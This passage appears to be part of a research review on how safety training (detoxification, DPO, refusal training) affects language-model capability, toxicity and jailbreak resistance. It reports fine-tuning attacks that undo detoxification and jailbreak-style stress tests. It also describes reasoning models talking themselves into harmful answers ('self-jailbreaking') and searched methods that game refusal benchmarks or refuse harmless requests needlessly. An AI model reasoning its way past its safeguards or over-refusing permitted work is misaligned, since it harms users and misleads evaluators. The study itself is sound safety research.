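The effect of SFT on toxicity depends heavily on the training text. When Wehner and Fritz trained the same model on 10,000 of the toxic comments themselves, its toxicity rate rose from 22% to 38%. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite a hate-speech dataset in harmless words with a similar meaning, then fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the result. The chance of at least one toxic output in 25 continuations fell from 42% to 18%.

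### Perplexity as a measure of cost

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. For a text with the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better. If a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2, its perplexity is about 4.5, so on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.5 equally likely tokens. The losses of 2.60 and 2.71 for the clean Olmo models correspond to perplexities of 13.5 and 15.0.

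Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and needs no questions or answer key. But it averages over every token, and most tokens depend more on grammar and context than on specialist knowledge. Suppose one token in 200 depends on such knowledge, and training cuts the probability of each of those tokens from 0.5 to 0.05. The average loss rises by only $\ln(10)/200 = 0.012$, which would raise a perplexity of 20.0 to 20.2. The same loss of knowledge could greatly lower the score on MMLU, because nearly every question depends on it.

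The change in perplexity also depends on the text used to measure it. Wehner and Fritz report that DPO raised perplexity from 39 to 41 on toxic comments excluded from the training data. Part of this rise may be intended, since a model that has learned to avoid toxic language should find such comments less likely. On Wikipedia text, perplexity was about 37 for all three versions of the model, which the researchers take as a sign that general capability remained intact.

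Perplexity rose more in other experiments. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) used DPO to cut the toxicity score of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.50 to 0.24, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text roughly doubled, from 7 to 15. Duan and colleagues lowered the same model's toxicity from 0.43 to 0.28, while perplexity rose only from 9.7 to 10.7. Yang and colleagues used about 12 times as many training pairs, which may explain the difference. However, the overlap between their model's continuations and the real Wikipedia text barely changed, so it is unclear how much ability the model lost.

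### MMLU before and after detoxification

Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, tested MMLU directly. In their method, self-reflective detoxification, a chat model continues prompts from ToxiGen and checks its own text for a list of warning words, such as "lazy" and "stupid". If it classifies a passage as toxic, it rewrites it. DPO then uses the rewritten passage as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one. The method produced 19,333 pairs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 9,230 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 20,000 prompts. The researchers tested the trained models on another 4,000 ToxiGen prompts.

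| Model | Toxic outputs, before → after | Perplexity, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.5% → 20.0% | 1.85 → 4.44 | 47.5% → 47.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.3% → 21.5% | 2.77 → 3.26 | 46.0% → 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 33.7% → 8.0% | 5.38 → 4.84 | 35.3% → 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.1% → 13.7% | 2.11 → 4.82 | 60.5% → 63.2% |

No model lost accuracy on MMLU, and GSM8K scores changed by only one point in the two models tested. The MMLU gains probably don't reflect new knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct usually scores well above 60%, so the test format may have lowered these models' scores, and they may have regained some of the lost points by giving answers in a better form.

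Toxicity fell much less on unfamiliar prompts. When Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on prompts from ParaDetox, a different dataset, its toxicity rate fell from 9.2% to 7.3%. That is a reduction of a fifth, compared with three-quarters on ToxiGen, though the researchers describe the ParaDetox result as strong generalization.

Training on text from other sources sometimes lowered MMLU scores more. Qwen's score fell from 60.5% to 58.2% after DPO on ParaDetox's human-written pairs, and to 57.9% on pairs from ChatGPT. This fits the earlier evidence for training a model on its own answers. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved slightly with both outside datasets, and the learning rates sometimes differed between datasets, so the source of the text is not the only possible explanation.

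In *UNIDETOX*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) found a clear loss after SFT on text from a weaker model. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 XL on hate speech, then generated text from words to which the original model gave a higher probability than the hateful copy did. They then fine-tuned larger base models on this text. The toxicity figures below give the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 continuations of a ToxiGen prompt, for the kinds of hate covered in training.

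| Model | Toxicity, before → after | Perplexity, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 58% → 29% | 8.56 → 7.70 | 41.7% → 36.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 60% → 33% | 10.69 → 7.85 | 39.3% → 34.0% |
| OPT-6.7B | 78% → 28% | 17.30 → 10.62 | 34.4% → 30.2% |

Perplexity improved in all three models, but each lost between 4 and 6 points on MMLU. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so LLaMA2 lost about a third of its margin above chance. A developer who checked only perplexity would have missed this loss. Lu and colleagues used LLaMA2-7B to calculate perplexity on the models' own outputs, and predictable text scores better on this measure. The outputs had become more repetitive: the share of distinct words in LLaMA2's continuations fell from 0.26 to 0.16.

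Much of the MMLU loss may not have come from removing toxicity. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2 on ordinary GPT-2 text, its toxicity hardly changed, but its MMLU score fell to 37.8%. The same fine-tuning reproduced most of Falcon's MMLU loss, but not OPT's.

### What DPO changes inside a model

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO lowers toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters. They created 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, each with one ordinary continuation and one steered towards toxic language. Training, which needed only about 6,000 of these pairs, lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 especially provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.3.

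The explanation centres on the model's MLP layers, each of which contains thousands of neurons. A neuron has a key vector $k_i$, which determines how strongly it responds to the model's current internal state $x$, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to that state:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

The function $f$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into values close to zero. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognize toxic comments, then looked for value vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. These "toxic vectors" make swear words and insults more likely when active.

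DPO left the toxic vectors almost unchanged, but tiny changes throughout the earlier layers shifted the internal state so that the toxic neurons responded less. Suppose a toxic neuron has key vector $k_i$, and $k_i \cdot x$ falls from 2 to 0.1. The neuron's activation would fall from 1.95 to 0.05, so its toxic vector would add almost nothing. Multiplying the key vector by 10 would raise the activation to 0.84. When Lee and colleagues did this to just seven toxic neurons, the toxicity score returned to 0.458, with no rise in perplexity.

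Later studies agree that DPO leaves the capacity for toxic language in place, but they find that toxic neurons explain only a small part of its effect. Yang and colleagues, including Lee, set the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activations and left the rest of the model unchanged. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, but only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. Most of the effect came from small shifts spread across the MLP neurons, including some that push the model away from toxic language. Duan and colleagues removed the 500 most toxic vectors, and toxicity scores fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model. Other vectors can evidently combine to produce the same toxic words.

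Gemma's internal states also still contain information about toxicity after DPO. Wehner and Fritz trained new probes on these states, and the probes scored between 0.77 and 0.99 at detecting toxic outputs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

If DPO only bypasses toxic language, further training could easily bring it back. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning attacks with either 10 toxic examples or 1,000 harmless ones readily reverse detoxification by DPO and similar methods. The paper's own method, which tries to make the model's internal states for toxic and harmless text indistinguishable, resisted these attacks better. Detoxification, like refusal training, is therefore safer to do after task fine-tuning than before it.

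### Whether refusal training lowers toxicity

None of these experiments trained a model specifically to refuse requests. Few if any published studies seem to have trained a model on refusals alone and then measured the toxicity of its continuations on RealToxicityPrompts or ToxiGen. The claim that refusal training makes a model's language less toxic is therefore largely an assumption.

Studies of refusal training usually count refusals rather than measure toxicity. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) adds refusals to general training data and measures how often the models decline unsafe requests and harmless ones that resemble them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* tracks how often the model rejects "toxic prompts" during SFT, but these are harmful requests from XSTest, not abusive text for the model to continue.

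Refusals can also distort the toxicity rate. Suppose 20% of a model's continuations are toxic, and it learns to refuse a quarter of all prompts, whether or not they are likely to produce toxic text. The toxicity rate falls to 15%, although the continuations it still writes are just as likely to be toxic as before. Fraser and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring only answers that are not refusals. GPT-4o-mini rarely complied with the hateful requests in their test, but after fine-tuning on Dolly, one of its answers was a threat to kill somebody for voting. They conclude that testing refusals is not enough.

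Released chat models offer indirect evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has had extensive safety training, could label ToxiGen statements as toxic or harmless almost perfectly. It still produced toxic text for 39.5% of their prompts, which asked it to continue a list of statements, many of them hateful. By contrast, Wehner and Fritz chose a version of Gemma without alignment training because the chat version hardly ever replied toxically to the comments they used. Their prompts asked for a response to a user, which is much closer to the conversations used in safety training. The comparison is only suggestive because the models and classifiers differ, but it fits the idea that a model learns to behave well in conversation without learning to avoid toxic language everywhere. A developer who wants less toxic language should therefore include training examples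 aimed at reducing it, not only refusals.

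## Training experiments on chat models: jailbreak rates and MMLU

Adding a safety stage to a finished chat model usually lowers its MMLU score by no more than a point or two. Scores for instruction following or open-ended answers often fall much more, and the size of the drop depends heavily on the model family. Most of these experiments start from a general chat model that hasn't been fine-tuned for a specialty such as medicine or mathematics, so they show how safety training affects general ability, not newly learned specialist skills.

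### A few hundred safety examples

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) made an early case for using very little safety data in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They took 20,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca and added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then used LoRA to train the base models LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on the mixture.

Without safety data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples made its answers much less harmful, as scored by a model trained to predict human ratings of harm. Adding 2,000 reduced accuracy on capability benchmarks only slightly: from 77.2% to 77.1% on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), from 34.8% to 34.6% on OpenBookQA (elementary science) and from 79.7% to 79.3% on PIQA (everyday physical reasoning).

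This does not show that a few hundred refusals are harmless as a separate last stage. Bianchi and colleagues mixed the refusals with at least ten times as many general instructions, so the model kept training on helpful answers while it learned to refuse. They did not test on MMLU, and researchers usually score tests like BoolQ by the likelihood of each answer, which hides needless refusals. On XSTest, the model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless questions.

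They also did not test jailbreaks, which they expected skilled attackers to find. One of their results suggests why refusals might not carry over to jailbreaks. Some versions learned to refuse from harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, and others from harmful instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking into one. The versions trained on questions complied more often with harmful instructions, and a jailbreak changes the wording of a request far more than turning a question into an instruction does.

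### DPO against unfamiliar jailbreaks

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues designed their Egida experiments to test whether safety training carries over to topics and jailbreak styles not used in training. They trained models on six broad topics, including cybercrime and violent crime, and 11 jailbreak styles. They then tested them on three other topics (illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crimes, and health) and nine other styles, including the two that had worked most often on the original models. However, seven of the nine styles are variants of one method, so the test is less varied than it sounds.

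The researchers applied DPO to four chat models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen2.5 7B and 72B. Each model had its own dataset of between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs, because the rejected answers had to be unsafe answers from that same model. On the unfamiliar topics and styles, the attack success rate (ASR) fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 pairs, except in Qwen2.5 7B, which improved steadily.

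The estimated cost of $3 to $20 per model covers only computing time for the final training run. The largest run needed about 10 hours of GPU time, but the researchers had to spread it over 64 GPUs to fit the model in memory. A small company could afford the run but might struggle to get that many GPUs.

Before training, larger models were safer. Model cards report an attack success rate on the Egida test of 47.1% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen (*Qwen2.5 7B Instruct Egida DPO*) and 23.5% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen (*Qwen2.5 72B Instruct Egida DPO*). During training, model family mattered more than size. The 8-billion-parameter Llama became safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen after training on only 1,000 pairs. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found nothing in the developers' technical reports to explain the difference.

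The number of safety pairs also mattered more than the number of topics or jailbreak styles they covered. Replacing some of these pairs with general preference data made the models less safe in every combination the researchers tried, so they advise against mixing the two.

The experiment used Llama Guard both to screen the preferred answers for training and to evaluate the final results, so the drop in attack success rate may be overstated.

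### Fixed answers and written answers

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues measured capability by the average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a suite of six benchmarks that they treat as a test with fixed answers. They also used the version of MMLU with written answers, where ROUGE measures how much each answer overlaps with the correct option. The table gives the scores published with three of the trained models, converted to percentages.

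| Model | ASR on Egida | Leaderboard average | MMLU with written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 34.7 → 3.8 | 45.3 → 45.3 | 64.6 → 64.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 27.4 → 0.9 | 57.5 → 57.7 | 72.6 → 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 47.1 → 32.2 | 48.8 → 48.8 | 33.1 → 29.6 |

The leaderboard averages hardly changed, but the large Llama model lost almost all of its score for written answers. If training had erased the relevant knowledge, the model's leaderboard average should have fallen too, so the damage must lie mainly in how the model responds.

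Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues suggest that needless refusals may explain the drop. After training on nearly 4,000 pairs, this model refused over 20% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench. But those prompts are meant to look dangerous, and most MMLU questions are not, so that refusal rate seems too low to explain the loss of 95% of the score.

A change of style could explain much of the rest. Suppose the correct option has four words and the model answers with a 60-word explanation that includes them. The answer contains 100% of the option's words, but they make up only 6.7% of the answer. The usual ROUGE score, which balances the two percentages, would be 12.5% even though the answer is correct. Someone would have to read the answers to learn how many were refusals, correct but long, or wrong.

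Both of the small Llama model's scores held steady in the main experiment. When the researchers trained it on 10,000 or more examples, adding prompts from other collections to Egida, its score for written answers dropped immediately, while its leaderboard average stayed fairly stable. With 50,000 examples, it refused up to 35% of the prompts in the full OR-Bench set and 70% of those in the hard subset, so refusals are a more plausible explanation for the drop here.

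By contrast, the large Qwen model's refusal rate stayed stable even with 100,000 examples, but its leaderboard average fell by around 10%. Needless refusals cannot explain that loss, so it looks more like a real decline in ability. The extra data came from different sources, so its quantity may not be the only cause.

In the main experiment, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues describe refusal rates as relatively stable in every model except the large Llama. However, the model card for the small Qwen model shows that its refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 2.1% to 2.9% on the full OR-Bench set, but from 17.5% to 24.0% on the hard subset. That subset has about 1,000 prompts, so the rise is too large to be chance. The large Llama was the safest of the four models, with an ASR of 0.9%, but it was also the most likely to refuse harmless prompts, so its low ASR may partly reflect a general tendency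 to refuse.

### Orthogonal gradient projection

Developers can try to protect general ability by changing the training step itself. Sun and colleagues developed a method called orthogonal gradient projection, which removes the part of each safety update that would affect a few chosen general abilities. It has four steps:

1. Choose a small set of examples for each ability to protect, and compute the gradient of the model's loss on each set. Sun and colleagues used about 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones.
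2. Convert these gradients into directions $u_1, \dots, u_m$ that have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. This prevents any overlap between the gradients from counting twice.
3. Compute the safety gradient and subtract the part that lies along each protected direction:

$$g_{\text{new}} = g_{\text{safe}} - \langle u_1, g_{\text{safe}} \rangle\, u_1 - \dots - \langle u_m, g_{\text{safe}} \rangle\, u_m$$

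4. Update the weights with what remains, $g_{\text{new}}$. Recompute the protected directions regularly, because they shift as the weights change. Sun and colleagues did so every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in SFT.

In an example model with only two weights, the one protected direction is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, which is also the gradient of the general loss, and the safety gradient is $(2, -4)$. The inner product of the two gradients is $1.2 - 3.2 = -2$, so they conflict. An ordinary step with a step size of 0.01 would lower the safety loss by about 0.20 but raise the general loss by 0.02. Subtracting $-2u$ from the safety gradient leaves $(3.2, -2.4)$, which is at right angles to $u$. A step of the same size with this gradient lowers the safety loss by about 0.16 and, to a first approximation, leaves the general loss unchanged.

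The guarantee holds only for small steps and for the abilities in the reference data. Qwen's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, recovered almost fully when Sun and colleagues protected truthfulness during DPO, but recovered little when they protected only helpfulness. The method also removes the protected part of an update even when the gradients agree, which prevents safety training from improving those abilities.

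### Scores with and without projection

Sun and colleagues trained two chat models on 10,000 safety examples using SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO, each with and without projection. Higher scores are better on all four tests in the table, including StrongREJECT, where a higher score means a safer model.

| Model and training | StrongREJECT | MMLU | IFEval | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct** | 56.6 | 71.1 | 67.3 | 1.9 |
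| SFT | 97.3 | 70.0 | 57.1 | 0.7 |
| SFT with projection | 94.8 | 70.9 | 60.3 | 2.9 |
| DPO | 97.7 | 66.2 | 41.2 | 0.3 |
| DPO with projection | 85.9 | 71.6 | 63.8 | 3.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 99.9 | 69.0 | 43.3 | 0.3 |
| SFT, then DPO, with projection | 94.5 | 70.0 | 57.7 | 3.3 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct** | 44.8 | 73.5 | 64.3 | 3.3 |
| SFT | 90.5 | 72.0 | 57.3 | 0.8 |
| SFT with projection | 87.4 | 73.2 | 63.0 | 3.6 |
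| DPO | 63.6 | 73.4 | 63.2 | 1.6 |
| DPO with projection | 72.6 | 72.8 | 63.4 | 3.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 95.5 | 72.1 | 51.9 | 0.5 |
| SFT, then DPO, with projection | 97.1 | 70.6 | 64.0 | 3.0 |

Ordinary safety training lowered MMLU by 0.1 to 4.9 points and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, by as much as 26. Projection recovered most of the IFEval loss in four of the six comparisons. Its effect on MMLU was mixed, and in both Qwen versions that included DPO, MMLU was lower with projection than without it.

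Most of the MMLU differences are too small to interpret. The published scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,400, so Sun and colleagues appear to have used about a tenth of the test. At 70% accuracy, two independent scores on 1,400 questions must be about 3.4 points apart to be clearly different. Only Llama's drop after DPO and its recovery with projection are larger than that.

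The gain in capability often came with some loss of safety. Projection lowered the StrongREJECT score in four of the six comparisons, with the largest drop in Llama after DPO, from 97.7 to 85.9. Some of the capability that projection preserved may therefore come from weaker safety training. The method worked best for Qwen after DPO, where projection raised the StrongREJECT score by 9 points and the SimpleQA score returned to its starting level.

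Sun and colleagues also report an "average gain" over the original model across ten tests, but advise readers to look at the individual scores. For SFT followed by DPO, projection raised this average from 19.7% to 33.0% in Llama and from 34.0% to 42.7% in Qwen. The measure averages relative changes, so a test with very low scores can dominate it. Llama's SimpleQA score was only 3 points higher with projection, but that is 158% of its original score of 1.9. This adds 15.8 points to the average, more than the whole improvement of 13.2. In Qwen, SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points.

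Projection also lowered the jailbreak rate on Qwen. The optimization attack succeeded 32% of the time after ordinary SFT and 26% of the time after SFT with projection. After DPO, the rate was 54% without projection and 24% with it. All the published rates are multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 test prompts. If there were 50, the difference after SFT is only three prompts.

The extra gradients increased the time for SFT from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Using LoRA as protection would have taken less computation, but it made matters worse in the longest pipeline. After SFT and DPO with LoRA, MMLU fell to 61.2 in Llama and 64.8 in Qwen, and IFEval fell to 16.8 and 29.4. A low-rank update can evidently do a lot of damage, although Xue and Mirzasoleiman got good results with LoRA in reasoning models.

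### Why Llama and Qwen react differently

Llama 3.1 changed more under DPO than Qwen2.5 in both sets of experiments. In Sun and colleagues' runs, DPO raised Llama's StrongREJECT score by 41 points and Qwen's by 19. It lowered Llama's IFEval score by 26 points and Qwen's by only 1. In Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' experiments, the Llama models learned to resist jailbreaks fastest, but one of them then refused too much.

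The pattern suggests that a model which learns refusals easily can also lose other behaviour easily. The cause could be how Meta and Alibaba trained the models, but neither experiment can isolate it. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that DPO was the best of six fine-tuning methods at restoring safety to chat models that they had deliberately made unsafe. Utility fell in Llama 3.1 but stayed stable in Gemma 2.

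The amount of training probably also matters. The small Llama model kept its capability scores after DPO on a few thousand Egida pairs with a very low learning rate. Its scores fell with 10,000 or more examples in Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' extra runs, and with 10,000 in Sun and colleagues' experiment. A developer who uses the same recipe on another model family, or adds more data, can't assume that the capability results will be the same.

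### Automated researchers and their capability checks

Researchers can test only a few recipes by hand. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for better ones at Anthropic. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one of ten alignment failures at a time. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU and could not use answers from a stronger model.

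In the jailbreak experiment, the agents trained Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft chat model. Their score came from HarmBench and JailbreakBench requests disguised by a string of adversarial text, a role-play or a rewording. The agents combined safety fine-tuning with edits to an internal direction associated with refusing, and later moved from supervised fine-tuning to preference training. Their top method also made the model safer on StrongREJECT, a benchmark they had not seen during the search.

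Chen and colleagues tested every method on 300 MMLU questions, 200 GSM8K problems and 200 IFEval prompts. They rejected any method whose 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below that of the original model. This rule is lenient because, with 300 questions and a score of 65%, each interval extends about 5.4 points in both directions, so two intervals separate only after a drop of nearly 11 points. Chen and colleagues put this threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points and acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that capability is unchanged.

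IFEval scores dropped in all ten tasks. In the jailbreak task and four others, the chosen method lowered IFEval by 9.5 to 12 points and still passed. MMLU scores held steady or rose in eight of the ten tasks, and GSM8K scores did so in seven. As in Sun and colleagues' results, knowledge stayed largely intact while instruction following got worse. Chen and colleagues scored MMLU by likelihood, so refusals and badly formatted answers would not have lowered the scores.

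The search may have made the IFEval loss larger. The agents tried many methods and used safety scores to rank those that passed. If methods can gain safety by losing a little capability, this ranking favours those that lose most of what the limit allows. A stricter limit, or a score that subtracts points for every loss, would remove that advantage.

Another jailbreak experiment shows that a search can easily overfit to one benchmark. Chen and colleagues gave each of three teams of agents a single benchmark to optimize for and measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the agents closed. For example, a model that improves from 60% to 90% closes 75% of the gap. The typical agent's best method closed 69.3% on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. The winning methods brought almost no improvement on average on refusal benchmarks that the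 teams had not optimized for.

Egida's training did carry over to unfamiliar jailbreaks, even with few styles in the data. The difference may be that Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues applied one fixed recipe, while the agents chose whichever of many methods scored best on a single test. Trying more methods makes it more likely that the winner scored well because of a quirk of that test.

Refusing more requests was one such shortcut. On HarmBench, methods that failed a separate check for needless refusals closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed closed 28.6%. In the worst case, the model complied with 6% of harmless requests, below the required 58%.

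The same trade-off appeared in a much larger model. When 12 agents spent a week training Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to improve on ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once, 90 of their 227 scored attempts failed at least one check. Of those, 84 refused too many harmless requests and 24 lost too much accuracy on GSM8K. The four attempts with the highest safety scores had both problems.

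## Training experiments on reasoning models

A reasoning model can lose far more capability from a safety stage than a chat model, which usually loses a point or two on MMLU. In one experiment, about ten minutes of refusal training on eight GPUs erased all the gains from reasoning training. Later experiments made models just as likely to refuse harmful requests with much less loss of capability, either by changing the training data or by limiting how much the weights could change.

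### Why reasoning training weakens refusals

Developers often build a reasoning model by training a chat model on worked solutions to problems in mathematics, science or code. The chat model already refuses most harmful requests and the new examples are harmless, but the resulting model often refuses far fewer. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) compared reasoning models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters with the models they came from, using harmful requests from StrongREJECT. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, while the reasoning models gave them to between 60% and 95%. These rates include mildly harmful answers, because the threshold was 2 on a harm scale from 1 to 5. Refusals fell sharply whether the developer had used SFT, reinforcement learning or both. One of the models, s1.1, was trained on only about 1,000 reasoning examples.

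The reasoning models could still identify harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, they chose "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. In many cases, a model's written reasoning identified a request as harmful and then gave a justification for answering it anyway. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the user has done nothing to disguise the request. They used GPT-5 to find such justifications, after checking its labels against 250 hand-labelled examples. Depending on the model, 20% to 60% of the harmful answers followed such reasoning, so other causes must explain the rest.

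The models did not copy these arguments from their training data. Yong and Bach searched s1.1's training examples for the phrases that most often appeared in the arguments and found none. To test whether the arguments affect the model, they made s1.1-7B rewrite each sentence containing one until the argument was gone, then compared the model's internal states after each version. The original sentences shifted those states towards complying and away from treating the request as harmful, while the replacements had almost no effect.

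*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether written reasoning makes a model less safe, using R1-7B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its large R1 model. Forcing R1-7B to leave its reasoning section empty raised its share of safe answers on StrongREJECT from 36% to almost 100%. However, forcing the models tested to reason for much longer also made them safer, especially the 70-billion-parameter version, so the amount of reasoning does not fully explain how safe a model is.

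The effect is much weaker in Qwen3, whose users can switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Latif and colleagues found that switching it on raised the share of unsafe answers from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter version. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the share rose only from 18.3% to 20.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. When they also counted harmful material in the reasoning itself, the unsafe rate rose by 5 to 13 percentage points at all four sizes they tested.

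Training for reasoning does not make every model less safe. One version of Olmo 3 went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on mathematics without first learning to refuse, so it had few refusals to lose. It gave unsafe answers to 35.1% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, compared with 39.0% for the base model. On AILuminate, the rate rose slightly, from 35.4% to 39.2%.

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) suggests another reason for the loss. In models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the internal direction that separates correct from incorrect reasoning is slightly opposed to the direction associated with refusing, with an average cosine of about −0.13 (−1 would mean exact opposites). Improving the reasoning would therefore push the model slightly away from refusing, but this opposition seems too weak to explain a drop from 95% refusals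 to 40% or fewer.

### Huang and colleagues' experiment

A developer who finds that reasoning training has weakened refusals can add a safety stage afterwards. Huang and colleagues tested how well this works on s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made from Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. They trained it on 1,000 safety examples for five epochs, with full fine-tuning and a learning rate of 0.00005. They then asked it 1,000 harmful questions from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. Their "harmful score" is the percentage of answers that a classifier from the same project labelled harmful.

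The researchers compared two kinds of safety data. They made the first, DirectRefusal, by pairing every harmful question with the same one-sentence thought, that the model should not answer, followed by a refusal. The second was a sample from SafeChain, a dataset by Jiang and colleagues in which the model reasons at length about the request before it answers. The sample contained only plainly worded harmful requests.

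| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after direct refusals | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

Training on direct refusals made the model almost completely safe on this test but lowered its average accuracy by 30.9 points. Reasoning training had added only 22.6 points, and the final model was less accurate than the original chat model on all three accuracy tests. A company that wanted a safe model would have done better to skip both stages, since the original model had a harmful score of 16.7 and better accuracy.

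Training on SafeChain lowered reasoning accuracy by 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions, nearly twice the chat model's rate. The evidence for this smaller loss is also weaker. The drop on AIME is three questions out of 30, well within sampling error, and the drop on GPQA is 14 out of 198. Only the drop on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, is just large enough to make chance unlikely, though all three scores fell, which strengthens the evidence somewhat.

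Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models, DeepSeek-32B and LIMO-32B, using GPQA as the only capability test.

| Model and measure | Before the safety stage | After direct refusals | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-32B, GPQA | 55.56 | 40.40 | 54.55 |
| DeepSeek-32B, harmful score | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| LIMO-32B, GPQA | 49.49 | 34.85 | 41.41 |
| LIMO-32B, harmful score | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

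Training on direct refusals again worked well for safety but lowered accuracy by about 15 points. After SafeChain training, DeepSeek-32B answered only two fewer GPQA questions correctly, but it was also only a little safer. LIMO-32B became no safer with SafeChain. Its harmful score went from 29.5 to 30.5, a change small enough to be chance, and its GPQA accuracy fell by 8 points.

Huang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-32B lost so little because a model from the same family wrote SafeChain's answers, so the text was already close to DeepSeek-32B's own style. One of the later methods started from this guess.

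They concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training and reasoning training are done in sequence. Their experiment supports a narrower claim because it tested only one training recipe, which used SFT with full fine-tuning and no harmless examples in the safety data. Such training can teach a model to stop thinking early or to refuse everything, and either would lower its mathematics score without removing any knowledge. The experiment also did not test jailbreaks.

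### SafeChain's claim that reasoning survives

Jiang and colleagues had reported the opposite result a few weeks earlier, using their full dataset. To build SafeChain, they drew 50,000 prompts equally from four groups: plain harmful requests, plain harmless ones, and disguised versions of each. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model generated five answers to each prompt, along with its reasoning. They kept a prompt only if Llama Guard classified all five answers as safe, then chose one of the five at random. This left 40,000 examples, 55% of them with harmless prompts.

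For comparison, they paired the same 40,000 prompts with safe answers from GPT-3.5, which contain no long reasoning. They then used SFT to train two small DeepSeek reasoning models, R1-7B and R1-8B, on each dataset. In the table, the safety columns give the percentage of safe answers, and LiveCodeBench tests models on harder programming problems.

| Model and safety data | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
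|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-7B** | 83.4 | 39.3 | 39.0 | 36.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-3.5 answers | 79.4 | 14.5 | 62.2 | 95.2 | 96.8 |
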